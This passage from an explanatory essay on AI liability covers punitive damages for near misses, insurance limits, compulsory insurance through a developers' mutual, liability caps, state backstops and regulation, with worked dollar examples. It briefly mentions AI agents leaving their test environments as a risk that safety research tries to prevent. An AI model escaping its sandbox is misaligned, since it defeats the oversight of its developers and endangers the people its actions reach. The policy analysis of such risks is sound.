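Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and insurance, and its system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $2 million. If near misses are 100 times as common as disasters, the chance of one is 1 per cent a year. A punitive award of $9.8 billion after a near miss would then close the gap by adding $98 million a year to the developer's expected costs, and the developer could pay it. But if near misses were as rare as disasters,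 the award would have to be $980 billion, far more than the developer could pay. Punitive awards for near misses therefore work only for the kinds of disaster that tend to follow near misses.

American courts would need to change a good deal to adopt it. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss caused $10 million of harm, the $9.8 billion award would be 980 times as large. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, relying mostly on the developer's records.

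Classifying a harm as an accident would matter less for punitive damages. California does not allow insurers to pay them, so the developer would have to pay even if the underlying harm was an accident. A developer that can pay therefore still has a strong incentive for safety. However, Weil and colleagues suggest that insurers might eventually cover liability from near misses, which California would have to permit.

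Punitive damages also require a successful claim, and Hugging Face may not have one if its losses were purely financial. Liability of any kind also gives developers little incentive to do research that benefits everyone. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that safety research is a public good. A developer that works out how to stop agents from leaving their test environments pays for the research, while its competitors share the benefit.

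### When the harm is larger than any firm can pay

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance. In 2025, Trout thought a sudden liability of that size would not bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft, but could plausibly bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, with Anthropic a possible exception because it might be able to raise more from investors. The largest developers therefore risk being unable to pay mainly in a catastrophe, but one lawsuit could bankrupt a small firm that builds robots or agents.

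Trout concludes that competition distorts large developers' decisions more than the prospect of bankruptcy does. Suppose the $3 million monitoring also delays a release, letting a competitor take $4 million of the developer's profit. The monitoring now costs the developer $7 million, so even a rich firm under strict liability would not buy it. Society loses little from the delay, because most of the $4 million has gone to another company. Requiring every developer to monitor its systems would remove the disadvantage.

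Compulsory insurance might have a similar effect, but Trout warns against a broad requirement with low limits. Insurers would exclude catastrophes and learn about other risks only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives (subsidiaries that cover only their parent company), so no outsider would check their precautions. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes from an independent insurer.

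Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of such cover, or $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million. Trout expects most to refuse to cover more than $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, under the threat that the government will otherwise make insurers cover the risk jointly. Developers understand the technology and would have reason to stop one another from taking reckless risks, but they might also agree to be lenient with one another. Cover of $2 billion would pay only 0.2 per cent of a $1 trillion loss, so the main benefit would have to come from preventing disasters.

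If a compulsory policy covered only accidents, the statute would have to state that a system's unplanned choices count as accidents. Otherwise, insurers could repeat the argument that succeeded against Meta.

Capping liability makes insurance easier to sell, because insurers know the most they could owe. But a low cap weakens a rich firm's incentive to prevent harm, just as having few assets weakens a poor firm's. With a cap of $400 million, the monitoring in the first example saves even the richest developer only $2 million a year, too little to justify buying it. A cap of $600 million would be just high enough to make the monitoring worth buying. Victims bear any losses above the cap unless somebody else pays, which is why the Price-Anderson Act pairs its cap with a commitment by Congress to consider further help.

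The remaining option is for the state to pay for the largest losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or limited their cover, and major building projects stalled because lenders required terrorism cover. The US government then supported the market. A government can pay claims that would ruin any insurer, but if it charges developers nothing, they have no financial reason to reduce the risk of the worst disasters. Trout suggests charging developers premiums that reflect the risk and spending some of the money on safety. Officials would then have to judge how careful each developer was, which cyber insurers found difficult with much smaller risks.

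Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require incident reports, audits and tests before anyone is hurt. Such rules apply equally to rich and poor developers, and do not depend on whether a court later calls the harm an accident. Shavell notes that regulators have to know which precautions to require. He also notes that a developer that follows the rules does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may release a system that does more harm than good.
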